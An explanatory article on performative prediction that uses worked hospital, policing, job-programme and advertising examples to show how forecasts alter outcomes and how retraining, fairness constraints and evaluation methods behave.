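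A stable model may not even be the best predictor. Suppose the hospital in the one-number case scores its forecasts by the squared error for each patient, counting a readmission as 1 and no readmission as 0. At the stable forecast of 20%, the average error is 0.16. A forecast of 27.5% would reduce actual readmissions to 16.25% and the average error to about 0.149, although the forecast would be about 11 points too high. Rarer readmissions are easier to predict, and this lowers the error by more than the inaccurate forecast raises it. The performatively optimal forecast therefore overstates the risk. Perdomo and colleagues make the same point with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. They also prove that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how strongly the loss responds to a change in the data. When predictions affect outcomes only weakly, the two models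 are nearly the same.

"Optimal" refers only to prediction, so an optimal model can be worse for people than a stable one. In a crude model of the doctors who withdraw treatment when a forecast of death is high, 40% of a group of patients would die without any forecast, and (40 + f/2)% would die with a forecast of f%. The stable forecast is 80%, and 80% die. The optimal forecast, which has the lowest squared error, is 100%, and 90% die. To reduce deaths, a hospital has to make that its objective, because neither retraining nor minimizing prediction error will do it.

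### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Police are more likely to discover crime where they patrol. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied the consequences for drug crime in Oakland, California. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, which flags the places with the highest predicted crime rate for extra patrols the next day. To estimate where drug users lived without relying on police records, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Applied to police records for 2011, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at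 similar rates.

Biased records alone produced that result, without a feedback loop. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols would raise the number of crimes observed in a flagged place by 20%, and fed the additional crimes into the next day's forecast. Predicted crime then became increasingly concentrated in the places the algorithm had already flagged.

The study did not observe a police force using the software. The 20% is an assumption, and the estimates also assume that people commit drug crimes where they live, according to HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary by Lum for a human rights research group. PredPol replied, in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it leaves drug crimes out of its predictions because police can enforce drug laws selectively. According to The Markup (2021),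 the company's founders later found in Los Angeles data that police arrested people of colour at about the same rate whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. That comparison doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because analysts often work from the same police records and their choices could be subject to the same loop.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn to show how such a loop can run away. The urn contains red balls for one district and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to that district and put the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. When the two districts have equal crime rates, the mix of colours settles at a random level, and the starting mix affects which levels are likely, so the police never learn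 that the rates are equal. When a visit has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the district with the 11% chance.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because those reports arrive regardless of where the officer is. If reports and discoveries carry equal weight, the paper's formula gives the district with the 11% crime rate 53.6% of the patrols, compared with its 52.4% share of the crime, which is a small error rather than a runaway loop. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both districts, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime. When they simulated PredPol's algorithm itself, it still seemed vulnerable to runaway feedback even with many reported incidents.

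"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" proposes discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover before updating the model. If an officer spends 90% of days in one district and 10% in another, the police drop 90% of the crimes discovered in the first and 10% of those discovered in the second. If the true crime rates are equal, the officer discovers nine times as many crimes in the first district, but both districts contribute equally to the update after the discards. Reported crimes need a separate adjustment because they don't come from patrols. In simulations with Oakland data, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the district with more crime. A simple urn model of predictive policing sent all of them there without the correction and approached the right share with it. With PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right share. The correction only accounts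 for how often officers visit each district, so it may fail if they look harder for crime in one than in the other.

### Medical models that learn from their own mistakes

The hospital's model underestimates risk after follow-up succeeds, but a model can also learn to overestimate risk if doctors act on its false alarms. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) examines how retraining compounds self-fulfilling forecasts of death in intensive care. If a false alarm leads doctors to withdraw treatment and the patient dies, the recorded death appears to confirm the forecast. When the model wrongly predicts survival, the patient is treated and dies anyway, so the record contradicts the forecast.

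The researchers simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, in which about 10% of the patients had died. Whenever the model raised a false alarm and the simulated doctor trusted it, they changed the recorded outcome from survival to death, then retrained the model on the altered records. At first, the model raised an alarm for 20% of the patients who would survive. This false positive rate rose with each update, even though the researchers reset the alarm threshold each time to hold it at 20%, because they had to set the threshold using the altered records. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, hardly changed because the ranking stayed much the same even as more survivors ended up above the threshold.

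Updating normally helps, and in the simulation without a loop, a model updated every year did much better than one left unchanged after 1997. With the loop, the unchanged model did better. Refitting on only the latest year's data, which had been the best policy in earlier work on clean records, was among the worst. The damage was slower when doctors were more sceptical of the model. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and the basic simulation assumes that every false alarm turns a survivor into a death.

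Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, which offers a rare estimate informed by a working system. They examined CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020 when patients on medical wards are likely to deteriorate. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts to judge how often an alert prevented deterioration, then used the results to simulate retraining. In the scenario closest to the real system, alerts prevented deterioration about 10% of the time. Any single retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the changes added up over time.

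Both teams tried leaving suspect cases out of the training data. In the intensive-care simulation, dropping every new patient the model had predicted would die worked almost as well as removing only the false deaths. Colacci and colleagues dropped patients who had triggered an alert but not deteriorated, and report that this may help. At the readmission hospital, though, the same step would remove the 1,600 flagged patients who stayed out of hospital and keep the 400 who came back. Combined with the records from the year before deployment, the remaining records would put the group's risk at about 42% instead of 30%. The patients would still get their follow-up, but the hospital would overestimate how many readmissions it was preventing.

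Retraining on altered records can also damage a model whose predictions didn't alter them. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation study in which acting on one model's predictions also affected the later performance of other models. If the hospital also had a model that predicted deaths after discharge, successful follow-up could make that model's training data misleading too.

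### A/B tests in which both groups train one model

A randomised experiment can still have this problem if data from both groups train the same model. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a video platform. One model predicts how likely a user is to finish a video, another predicts how long the user will watch, and the platform ranks videos by a weighted sum of the two. It tests a new ranking that gives more weight to watching time, so the treatment group sees more long videos. The platform then retrains both models on pooled data from the two groups, which shifts the predictions and changes the control group's recommendations too.

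The platform wants to know how outcomes would differ if everyone had the new ranking rather than the old one. The test compares two groups whose models are both trained on a mixture of data from the two rankings, so the difference it measures can be larger or smaller than the one the platform wants to know. If the hospital ran a similar trial and gave follow-up to a random half of the flagged patients, the pooled readmission rate would be 25%. The retrained model would then flag nobody, and follow-up would stop in both halves, which could end the trial.

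One solution is to train a separate model on each group's data, but each model then has less data to learn from. Si instead proposes training both models on all the data, but weighting the records differently for each. Let p be the share of users in the treatment group, and let e(x) be the probability, estimated by another model, that a record with characteristics x came from that group. The treatment group's model weights each record by e(x)/p, and the control group's by (1 − e(x))/(1 − p). Suppose the groups are equal in size, and long videos make up 60% of what the treatment group watches and 40% of what the control group watches. Long videos then make up half of the pooled data. A long video came from the treatment group with probability 0.6, so it gets a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 in that group's model, while a short one gets 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The weighted share of long videos is 0.5 × 1.2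 = 60%, the same as in the treatment group's own data.

Si proves that correct weights recover each group's own distribution, and that no other method that avoids shifting the training data has lower variance. But the platform has to estimate the weights, and the evidence that the method works with estimated weights comes from simulations.

### The state of the theory

The mathematics has advanced a good deal since 2020, but mostly for stable models. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains why optimal models are harder to find. An organisation can check that a model is stable using only the data that model produces, but to check that it is optimal, the organisation must know how every alternative would perform on the data that alternative would produce. Few organisations can deploy hundreds of models to find out, so they need a mathematical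 description of how people respond, and errors in that description carry over to the result. The basic theory also assumes that a model always produces the same population, no matter which models came before it. That assumption doesn't hold for Google's users, who took months to change how they treated advertisements.

When effects are strong, repeated retraining may never converge. A partial solution is to choose at random among several models, because the mixture can be stable even when retraining is not. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) builds on this finding. The readmission hospital could create a nearly stable mixture by choosing at random, with equal probability, between a model that scores the high-risk patients just above 25% and one that scores them just below. These patients' average readmission rate would be 25%, and retraining on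 the combined data would change almost nothing. But this stability would not improve patients' outcomes, because the hospital would still prevent only 100 readmissions a year, the same as with the alternating models.

Little of this has been tested in the field. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit data, but they invented how applicants respond to the model. The Oakland, intensive-care and A/B testing results all come from simulations, and even the CHARTwatch study simulated the retraining. Fybish and Susnjak reviewed 84 works and concluded that practitioners lack a straightforward way to assess how strongly their predictions change outcomes. They propose a framework for doing so.

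Many organisations don't keep the records needed for such an assessment. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026), in *When Prediction Shapes the Future*, call for logs that link each outcome to the model version, the forecast, the rule that turned it into an action, the action itself and any human override. They warn that AI agents which store the results of their own actions as memory could repeat the hospital's mistake many times. With such a log, the hospital's analysts would see that the 20% rate came from patients who had received follow-up, but they would still need other evidence to learn what the rate would have been without follow-up.

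## How can the effect be estimated before deployment?

An organisation has to choose what to forecast before it can estimate the effect. Researchers disagree about the right target when forecasts influence outcomes. It could be the outcome that the forecast will bring about, the forecast that has the best consequences, or the outcome that would follow from each available action.

### What to forecast

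A forecaster can publish a number that will still come true after people react to it, as in the election example from 1954. Retraining that settles on a stable model produces the same kind of forecast. Such a forecast can be accurate and still do harm, as the lender's did, and Zezulka and Genin make this objection using the example of asthmatic pneumonia patients. Suppose doctors treat patients more intensively when the predicted risk of death is higher. If the forecast is low, the patients go home and more of them die than predicted. A high forecast also turns out wrong, because intensive care saves most of the patients. Only a middling forecast comes true, because it leaves the doctors unsure and they provide a middling level of care. The patients would do better with the high forecast, even though it is wrong.

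Another option is to issue whichever forecast leads to the best results, accurate or not. In the philosophical paper *Performative Paternalism*, Zezulka and Genin call this the "strategy of manipulation" and expect it to stop working once people notice. In an invented example, caseworkers in the Austrian city of Graz reserve the best training courses for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment. The modellers want to narrow the gap between men and women, so they label more women as moderate risks. The caseworkers eventually notice that the scores have shifted and suspect that the model understates risk. They start giving the places to people with low scores, who are more often men.

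Some methods avoid the deception by openly recommending the decisions that best serve a stated goal. But their output is a list of people, which doesn't help colleagues who disagree about the goal. Suppose one caseworker wants to train the hundred neediest people and another wants to train the hundred who would gain most. A man is on the first list but not the second, and neither list shows how much he would gain. If the caseworkers knew that training would cut his risk from 70% to 40%, they might well agree to train him.

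For this reason Zezulka and Genin want modellers to forecast the counterfactual outcome under each action. They also think it removes an ambiguity. "This patient is at high risk" can mean high risk whatever the staff do, or high risk unless they step in. An ordinary statistical forecast means something else again, namely the risk if staff treat this patient as they have usually treated similar ones. In symbols, it forecasts

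Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D)

where Y¹ is the outcome with the action, Y⁰ is the outcome without it, and D is 1 if the staff act and 0 if they don't. For asthmatics the old records mostly contain Y¹, and a doctor who reads the low forecast as Y⁰ sends them home. At the readmission hospital, a flagged patient's report would show both figures, 30% without follow-up and 20% with it.

This proposal assumes that announcing the two figures doesn't change them. It could fail if doctors became complacent after hearing that a patient would do well in hospital. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when the assumption is safe. If we know only which variables influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if fixing the action cuts every link between forecast and outcome. In the paper's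 simplified Covid example, officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents one. No single forecast can then be correct, because a high one prevents the outbreak and a low one permits it. But a pair of forecasts, a large outbreak without distancing and a small one with it, is correct whatever the officials do.

Even then, a forecaster may have reason to lie. Boeken and colleagues prove that the usual ways of scoring accuracy generally fail to reward correct forecasts of this kind. Suppose follow-up would cut a patient's risk from 90% to 50%, and the hospital pays an outside vendor more when the squared error of its forecasts is lower. If the vendor forecasts honestly, the patient gets follow-up and the expected error is 0.25, because a 50% risk is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If the vendor falsely claims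 that follow-up would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds it, and the correct forecast of 90% has an expected error of only 0.09. Nobody tests the false 95%, because no such patient gets follow-up. One remedy is to pay the vendor for good outcomes and add a suitably scaled reward for accuracy.

The best argument for using ordinary forecasts is that effects are much harder to estimate than outcomes. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), in *The Amenability Framework*, give the example of advertising, where a campaign may influence only 200 or 300 of every 100,000 consumers. Estimates of how such a small effect varies from person to person are mostly noise. Predicting who will buy is easier, and those predictions may rank people by effect quite well if the people most interested in the product are also the easiest to persuade. Fernández-Loría and Loría call a person's tendency to be influenced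 *amenability*, and argue that a score is useful for targeting if it reflects amenability and rises with it. In their advertising data, predictive models ranked people by effect better than direct estimates of the effect did.

Whether this carries over to the hospital depends on who benefits from follow-up. In the earlier example with two groups of flagged patients, follow-up cut the risk by 6 points for the frail and 14 points for the others. A pilot with 260 patients in each arm, half of them frail, would rank the two groups wrongly by chance about one time in seven. The risk score would rank them wrongly every time, because the frail have a higher risk but benefit less. If follow-up instead cut everyone's risk by a third, the risk score would always rank the groups correctly, while the pilot would still sometimes get the order wrong. Only evidence about effects can show which situation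 the hospital is in. A ranking also leaves out the size of the effect, so the hospital couldn't use one to predict how many readmissions it will prevent.

Zezulka and Genin accept that ordinary forecasts are enough for some decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one does not affect the rain. They do not determine how often ordinary forecasts mislead people when the decision does change the outcome.

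### A formula for outcomes after deployment

Suppose an agency has records from before a new rule and wants to know how outcomes will change under it. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, prove a theorem about when the records are enough. They had illustrated the idea with a toy model a year earlier, in *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (Zezulka and Genin, 2023). Let A be a person's group, such as men or women, X the person's other recorded characteristics, D the decision and Y the outcome. Then

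P_after(Y | A) = Σ P_before(Y | A, X, D) × P_before(X | A) × P_after(D | A, X)

where the sum runs over every combination of characteristics and decision that will occur under the new rule. The first factor is how often the outcome followed that decision for such people in the past. The second is how common such people are in the group. Both come from the old records. The third is how often the new rule will lead to that decision, which the agency has to work out from its plans.

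The hospital isn't comparing groups, so it can drop A. High-risk patients are 20% of the total and will all get follow-up, and the other 80% will get none. The forecast readmission rate is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 12%, down from 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 14%. The third factor has to reflect what the staff will do in practice. If the nurses visit only half of the flagged patients, the forecast is 13%.

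The theorem depends on five assumptions. *Consistency* means that when a person receives an action, their recorded outcome is the one that action produces, both before and after deployment. It fails if the action changes but keeps its name, for instance if nurses in the pilot spent an hour with each patient and the hospital later replaces the visits with five-minute phone calls.

*Unconfoundedness* means that the recorded characteristics include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. A fully automated rule meets this condition because it can only use recorded information, but people often use unrecorded information too. If nurses tended to visit patients who seemed confused but didn't record the confusion, the visited patients would do worse than unvisited patients with the same recorded characteristics, and the visits would seem less useful than they were.

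*No unprecedented decisions* is another name for the overlap condition. A job centre violates this condition if it plans to send a woman on a course it has never sent a woman on before. The hospital's own records also violate it, so the 0.20 in the hospital's calculation comes from the pilot.

*Stable effects* means that each action works as well as before for the same kind of person. This fails when a programme helps some people at the expense of others, as the French job counselling did, because the effect then depends on how many people take part. A recession can also change the effects, but Zezulka and Genin don't see that as a threat to their method, because they want to forecast what the rule would change if everything else stayed the same.

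Finally, *no feedback* means the mix of people stays the same. Zezulka and Genin admit this is strictly false for a job centre, since some of the people it helps will lose their jobs again and return with different work histories. They hope the error is small because far more people are employed than unemployed. At the hospital, patients who learn to exaggerate their symptoms would violate the assumption. Under this assumption, the formula forecasts the first effect of a rule, not the result of several rounds of adaptation.

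*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) warns that when a hospital combines an effect from a trial with its own risk model, the estimate of the effect has to take account of the same patient characteristics as the model. Otherwise the forecast can be biased even if the treatment works equally well for everyone, depending on the scale on which the trial reports its result. Many trials report odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose a treatment halves every patient's odds of readmission, and half of the patients in a trial start at a risk of 50% and half at 10%. Their risks fall to 33.3% and 5.3%, so the average falls from 30% to 19.3%. The odds calculated from these averages fall by only 44%. A hospital that applied this figure to a patient at 50% would forecast 35.8% instead of 33.3%. Average differences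 in percentage points don't have this problem if the effect in points is the same for everyone.

### A simulation with Swiss job seekers

Zezulka and Genin tested their method on records of people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They kept only the German-speaking cantons and removed people who had found work before a programme could have started. This left 64,296 people, and they used half (32,148) for the simulation. The outcome was long-term unemployment, meaning twelve consecutive months without work after the programme began.

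Most people had not taken part in a programme. The rest had taken one of six: vocational training, computer courses, language courses, job-search programmes, employment programmes or personality training. Vocational training and computer courses each lowered the estimated risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. In the simulated half, only 869 people had taken one of the two most effective programmes, while 5,868 had taken a job-search programme.

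In 2003, caseworkers assigned people to programmes at their own discretion. The simulation replaces that discretion with a risk score, a priority list and a method for choosing programmes. The Belgian list, modelled on practice in Flanders, puts people with the highest risk first. The Austrian list follows a proposal to concentrate on people with middling prospects, so it starts with those between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk and puts everyone else at the end in random order. Each person on a list then gets either the available programme with the best estimated effect or a random one. Zezulka and Genin treat these two methods of choosing programmes as the best and worst that caseworkers might achieve.

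They also compared an ordinary risk score with two that they had constrained to be "fair" to men and women. *Statistical parity* requires that the scores not depend on gender. *Equal opportunity* requires that the model identify the same share of the women and of the men who do become long-term unemployed. The constraints were approximate, and all three scores classified about 64% of people correctly. With the programmes at their original size, the simulation gave these rates of long-term unemployment, in per cent:

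| Priority | Risk score | Choice of programme | All | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, 2003 | None | Caseworkers | 41.4 | 43.6 | 39.7 | 3.9 |
| Belgian | Unconstrained | Best estimated effect | 38.6 | 40.4 | 37.2 | 3.2 |
| Belgian | Statistical parity | Best estimated effect | 38.6 | 40.8 | 36.8 | 3.9 |
| Belgian | Equal opportunity | Best estimated effect | 38.6 | 40.9 | 36.8 | 4.1 |
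| Austrian | Unconstrained | Best estimated effect | 38.6 | 40.5 | 37.1 | 3.4 |
| Belgian | Unconstrained | Random | 40.0 | 42.1 | 38.5 | 3.6 |

(The gaps come from unrounded rates.)

The unconstrained score narrowed the gender gap from 3.9 points to 3.2, while the equal-opportunity score widened it to 4.1. Women face a higher risk, so an unconstrained score gives them more of the places in effective programmes. The constraints lower women's scores towards men's, so some of those places go to men. Both sexes still did better than in 2003 under every rule in the table. The difference between 40.4% and 40.9% is roughly 70 women in the simulated group.

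The overall unemployment rate in the paper's tables is 38.6% with or without the constraints, so they don't support the abstract's further claim that the constraints undermine efforts to lower unemployment overall. The tables do support the conclusion that giving low priority to people at the highest risk brings no gain in efficiency, since the Austrian list produced the same overall rate as the Belgian one and a slightly larger gender gap. The gap between Swiss citizens and non-citizens fell from 15.8 points in 2003 to 9.5 under the Belgian list with unconstrained scores and the best programmes.

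When Zezulka and Genin made every programme five times larger, the unconstrained Belgian rule cut the gender gap to 0.9 points and the overall rate to 34.6%. With the equal-opportunity score, the gap was 3 points. These forecasts rely heavily on the programmes' effects staying the same as they expand, but five times as many graduates of computer courses might compete for the same jobs.

All of these figures are simulated forecasts, and nobody has checked them by deploying the rules. They also have no margins of error, because Zezulka and Genin didn't account for uncertainty in the estimated effects. The simulation seems to use the same estimates to choose each person's programme and to predict the result, so the best-programme figures are probably too optimistic, a bias known as the winner's curse. The comparison between fairness constraints is less affected by this bias, because the constraints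 also widened the gap when programmes were assigned at random, from 3.6 points to 4.0 under equal opportunity.

### Reweighting old decisions

An organisation that has kept a log of its decisions can also estimate the results of a new rule without modelling outcomes at all. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*, "policy" being their word for a decision rule. The analyst gives extra weight to past cases in which the staff happened to do what the new rule would do, so that these cases also represent similar people whom the staff treated differently. With n cases in the log, the estimated average outcome under the new rule is

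(1/n) Σ Yᵢ × p_new(Dᵢ | Xᵢ) / p_old(Dᵢ | Xᵢ)

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old rules take the logged decision Dᵢ for a person with characteristics Xᵢ.

Suppose a neighbouring hospital has for years sent nurses to visit some of its high-risk patients. A visit lowers the risk of coming back from 40% to 34% for its 1,000 frail patients, and from 20% to 6% for the 1,000 others. The nurses visited 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others. Of the 1,000 patients they visited, 272 frail patients and 12 others came back, a rate of 28.4%. Of the 1,000 they didn't visit, 240 came back, or 24%, so a simple comparison makes the visits look harmful.

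To estimate what would happen if the nurses visited everyone, the analyst divides each count of readmissions among visited patients by the probability of a visit. The 272 frail patients become 272/0.8 = 340, and the 12 others become 12/0.2 = 60. The total is 400 readmissions among 2,000 patients, or 20%, which is correct. For unvisited patients, dividing by the probability of no visit gives 80/0.2 + 160/0.8 = 600, or 30%. The visits would therefore cut the rate by ten percentage points.

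Without overlap, the method gives wrong estimates and no error message. If the nurses had visited every frail patient and none of the others, the log would contain 340 readmissions among visited patients, each with a weight of 1. Dividing by all 2,000 patients gives 17%, which is too low because this counts the less frail patients as if none would be readmitted. Dividing by the 1,000 visited patients gives 34%, which is far too high because this applies the frail patients' rate to everyone.

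A little overlap isn't much better than none. If the nurses had visited 1% of the less frail patients, ten people would represent all 1,000, each with a weight of 100. One readmission among them would raise the estimated overall rate by five percentage points.

Analysts can make the estimate more reliable by combining the weights with a model of outcomes. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that 10% of the less frail patients would be readmitted after a visit, or 100 if all 1,000 were visited. For the 200 whom the nurses visited, it predicts 20 readmissions, but only 12 occurred. Each visited patient stands for five, so the shortfall of 8 becomes 40, and the corrected forecast is 100 − 40 = 60. Statisticians call this method *doubly robust* because it gives the right answer on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. The method still requires unconfoundedness and overlap.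 Zezulka and Genin used a version of it to estimate the effects of the Swiss programmes.

### When past predictions reveal their own effects

Sometimes the log contains predictions but not what people did in response to them. For example, a bank may know the default risk its old model assigned to each borrower and whether the borrower defaulted, but not how much the prediction contributed to the default by raising the interest rate. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* examines when such records are enough to forecast outcomes under a new model.

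Records from an old model are generally not enough to estimate the effect of a new one. If the old model always gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics, the records can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the characteristics. Suppose the predicted risk is always 2x, where x measures a borrower's debt, and the default rate is 10x. Debt may account for all of it, or the rate may be 4x plus three times the prediction, which also comes to 10x. Both explanations fit every record, but they lead to different forecasts for a new model that predicts x. The default rate would stay at 10x under the first and fall to 7x under the second.

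*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* describes three conditions under which analysts can separate the effects:

- The predictions contain some randomness, for instance because the organisation added noise to protect privacy. Similar people then receive different predictions, and the analyst can compare them. The results hold only for new predictions within the range that such people have already received.
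- The old model is more complicated than the real relationship between characteristics and outcomes. If debt affects defaults in a straight line but the old model predicted 2x + x², any curve in the default rate must come from the predictions.
- The predictions fall into categories, such as "high risk" and "low risk". People just above and just below the boundary are nearly identical, so a jump in outcomes at that point reveals the effect of the label.

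With complicated models or categories, the analyst has to assume that the effect of a prediction adds to the effects of a person's characteristics. If it doesn't, a comparison at the boundary shows only the effect near the boundary. The readmission hospital's model gives only two scores, 10% and 30%, so nobody is near the 25% threshold.

When one of the conditions holds, an analyst can train a second model to forecast outcomes, using the old model's predictions as one of its inputs, and then replace those predictions with the new model's. In experiments with census data and invented effects, this worked under each of the three conditions. Without any of them, adding the prediction as an input made the forecasts worse. The method requires organisations to record their predictions, and it assumes that a prediction affects only the person it is about and that the mix of people stays the same.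 The paper recommends using it for small, gradual changes to a model, because forecasts depend more on the assumptions as the difference between the new model and the old one grows.

### Assigning predictions at random

An organisation with no such records can randomise predictions itself. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a test that the organisation can run while it is still collecting data, before it trains a model. It assigns each case a prediction of "high risk" or "low risk" by coin toss, lets people act on the predictions as they normally would, and compares the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions influence them. Using an expert's labels instead of a coin toss wouldn't work, because the expert's high-risk cases would probably turn out worse even if nobody acted on the labels.

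The number of cases needed in each group depends on the two outcome rates, a and b:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The 3.841 is the value that the statistic in a chi-squared test, a standard test for comparing such rates, must exceed to be significant at the usual 5% level. The formula gives about 144 cases per group to detect a difference between 30% and 20%, and about 3,950 for 30% against 28%, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

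These numbers are smaller than a careful organisation would want, because tests of these sizes have only about an even chance of detecting the effect. The formula sets the test result for an average sample equal to the threshold, so chance will push the results of about half of real samples below it. By the usual calculation, an 80% chance of detection requires roughly twice as many cases, about 290 and 8,100 per group.

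Randomly assigning flags among the high-risk patients would be a useful variation on the hospital's pilot. Randomly assigning visits measures only the effect of a visit, while this test would measure the effect of a flag, including the cases in which nurses ignore it. If nurses visited only half of the flagged patients, the rates would be 25% with a flag and 30% without, and the formula would give about 610 patients per group instead of 144.

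Gower-Winter and Krempl tested the method mostly on public datasets with invented effects added. They found no dataset made for studying the question, so for a real case they used data from a Japanese fashion website that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. They treated left or right as the "prediction" and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section, but they detected no effect in the women's section. The men's effect was so small that the method detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. The example shows that the method can need very large samples to detect a small effect, but a position on a web page isn't much like a forecast about a person.

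Random predictions also raise an ethical problem when the stakes are high, since some patients would receive a label that the staff have good reason to think is false. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be wrong if its effect is too subtle to detect with an acceptable number of random predictions and no other method is available. A model can also be harmful even when the basic test finds no effect, because the test compares only overall rates. If a flag lowered the risk of readmission by ten points for half of the patients and raised it by ten points for the other half, the two groups being compared would have the same readmission rate, and the test would find no effect however many patients took part.

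## Can a system look accurate after deployment and still do harm?

After a year of follow-up, the hospital's model looks worse than before. It gave the 2,000 flagged patients a 30% risk, but only 20% came back. Its AUC has also fallen, from about 0.63 to 0.58.

When a model gives only two scores, the AUC is the average of two shares: the share of readmitted patients who had a flag, and the share of other patients who had none. Without follow-up, 600 of the 1,400 readmitted patients had a flag (42.9%) and 7,200 of the other 8,600 had none (83.7%), so the AUC is 63.3%. With follow-up, the shares are 400 of 1,200 (33.3%) and 7,200 of 8,800 (81.8%), so it is 57.6%. The model scores patients the same way in both cases, but its AUC fell because the nurses prevented 200 readmissions, all of them among flagged patients.

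The same arithmetic gives the result for other effects of follow-up:

| Flagged patients' risk with follow-up | Total readmissions | Forecast of 30% is | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (follow-up does harm) | 1,600 | 10 points too low | 0.68 |
| 30% (no effect) | 1,400 | Exact | 0.63 |
| 20% (as in the pilot) | 1,200 | 10 points too high | 0.58 |
| 10% (same as everyone else) | 1,000 | 20 points too high | 0.50 |

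The AUC is highest when follow-up harms patients, and the forecast is exact only when follow-up has no effect. If the visits worked so well that flagged patients were no more likely to return than other patients, the flag would appear to predict no better than chance.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe how a model can appear less accurate because it helps doctors prevent the outcomes it predicts. In their example, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will probably develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and a steroid, the blood pressure holds, and the warning is counted as a false alarm. Staff may then lose trust in a model that is helping them. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how often staff act on the warnings. If accuracy drops while staff follow the model closely,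 the drop may be a sign that the warnings are working. If staff mostly ignore the model, the drop must have another cause.

### Harm that raises the AUC

A model can also look accurate after deployment while doing harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They call a model *harmful* for a group of patients if deploying it makes that group's outcomes worse than they were under the earlier treatment policy. They call it *self-fulfilling* if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. In this sense, the term describes how well the model ranks all the patients, not whether any one forecast makes itself true, so a model that changes nothing is also self-fulfilling.

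In their main example, which is hypothetical, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will live another six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre now withholds radiotherapy from the patients who would benefit and gives it to those who gain nothing from it.

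Suppose there are 1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours and 1,000 with fast-growing ones. If everyone receives radiotherapy, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second survive six months. Without radiotherapy, survival stays at 60% in the first group but falls to 20% in the second. The new rule leads to 200 more deaths within six months, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

Doctors do use forecasts this way. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant specifically to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

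In the simple setting studied, if a hospital that used to treat everyone starts treating only patients with a good forecast, and treatment would have helped the others, the change harms those patients and the model's AUC rises. This happens however accurate the model was before deployment, so even an excellent validation study doesn't protect against it.

The AUC rises when the outcomes of the two groups move further apart and falls when they move closer together. Since the new rule changes the treatment of only one group, an analyst who knows which group it is can work out whether the change did harm:

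| New rule treats | Earlier policy treated | Whose treatment changes | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Everyone | Patients with a poor forecast lose it | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | No one | Patients with a good forecast gain it | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Low-risk patients lose it | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | High-risk patients gain it | Harm | Benefit |

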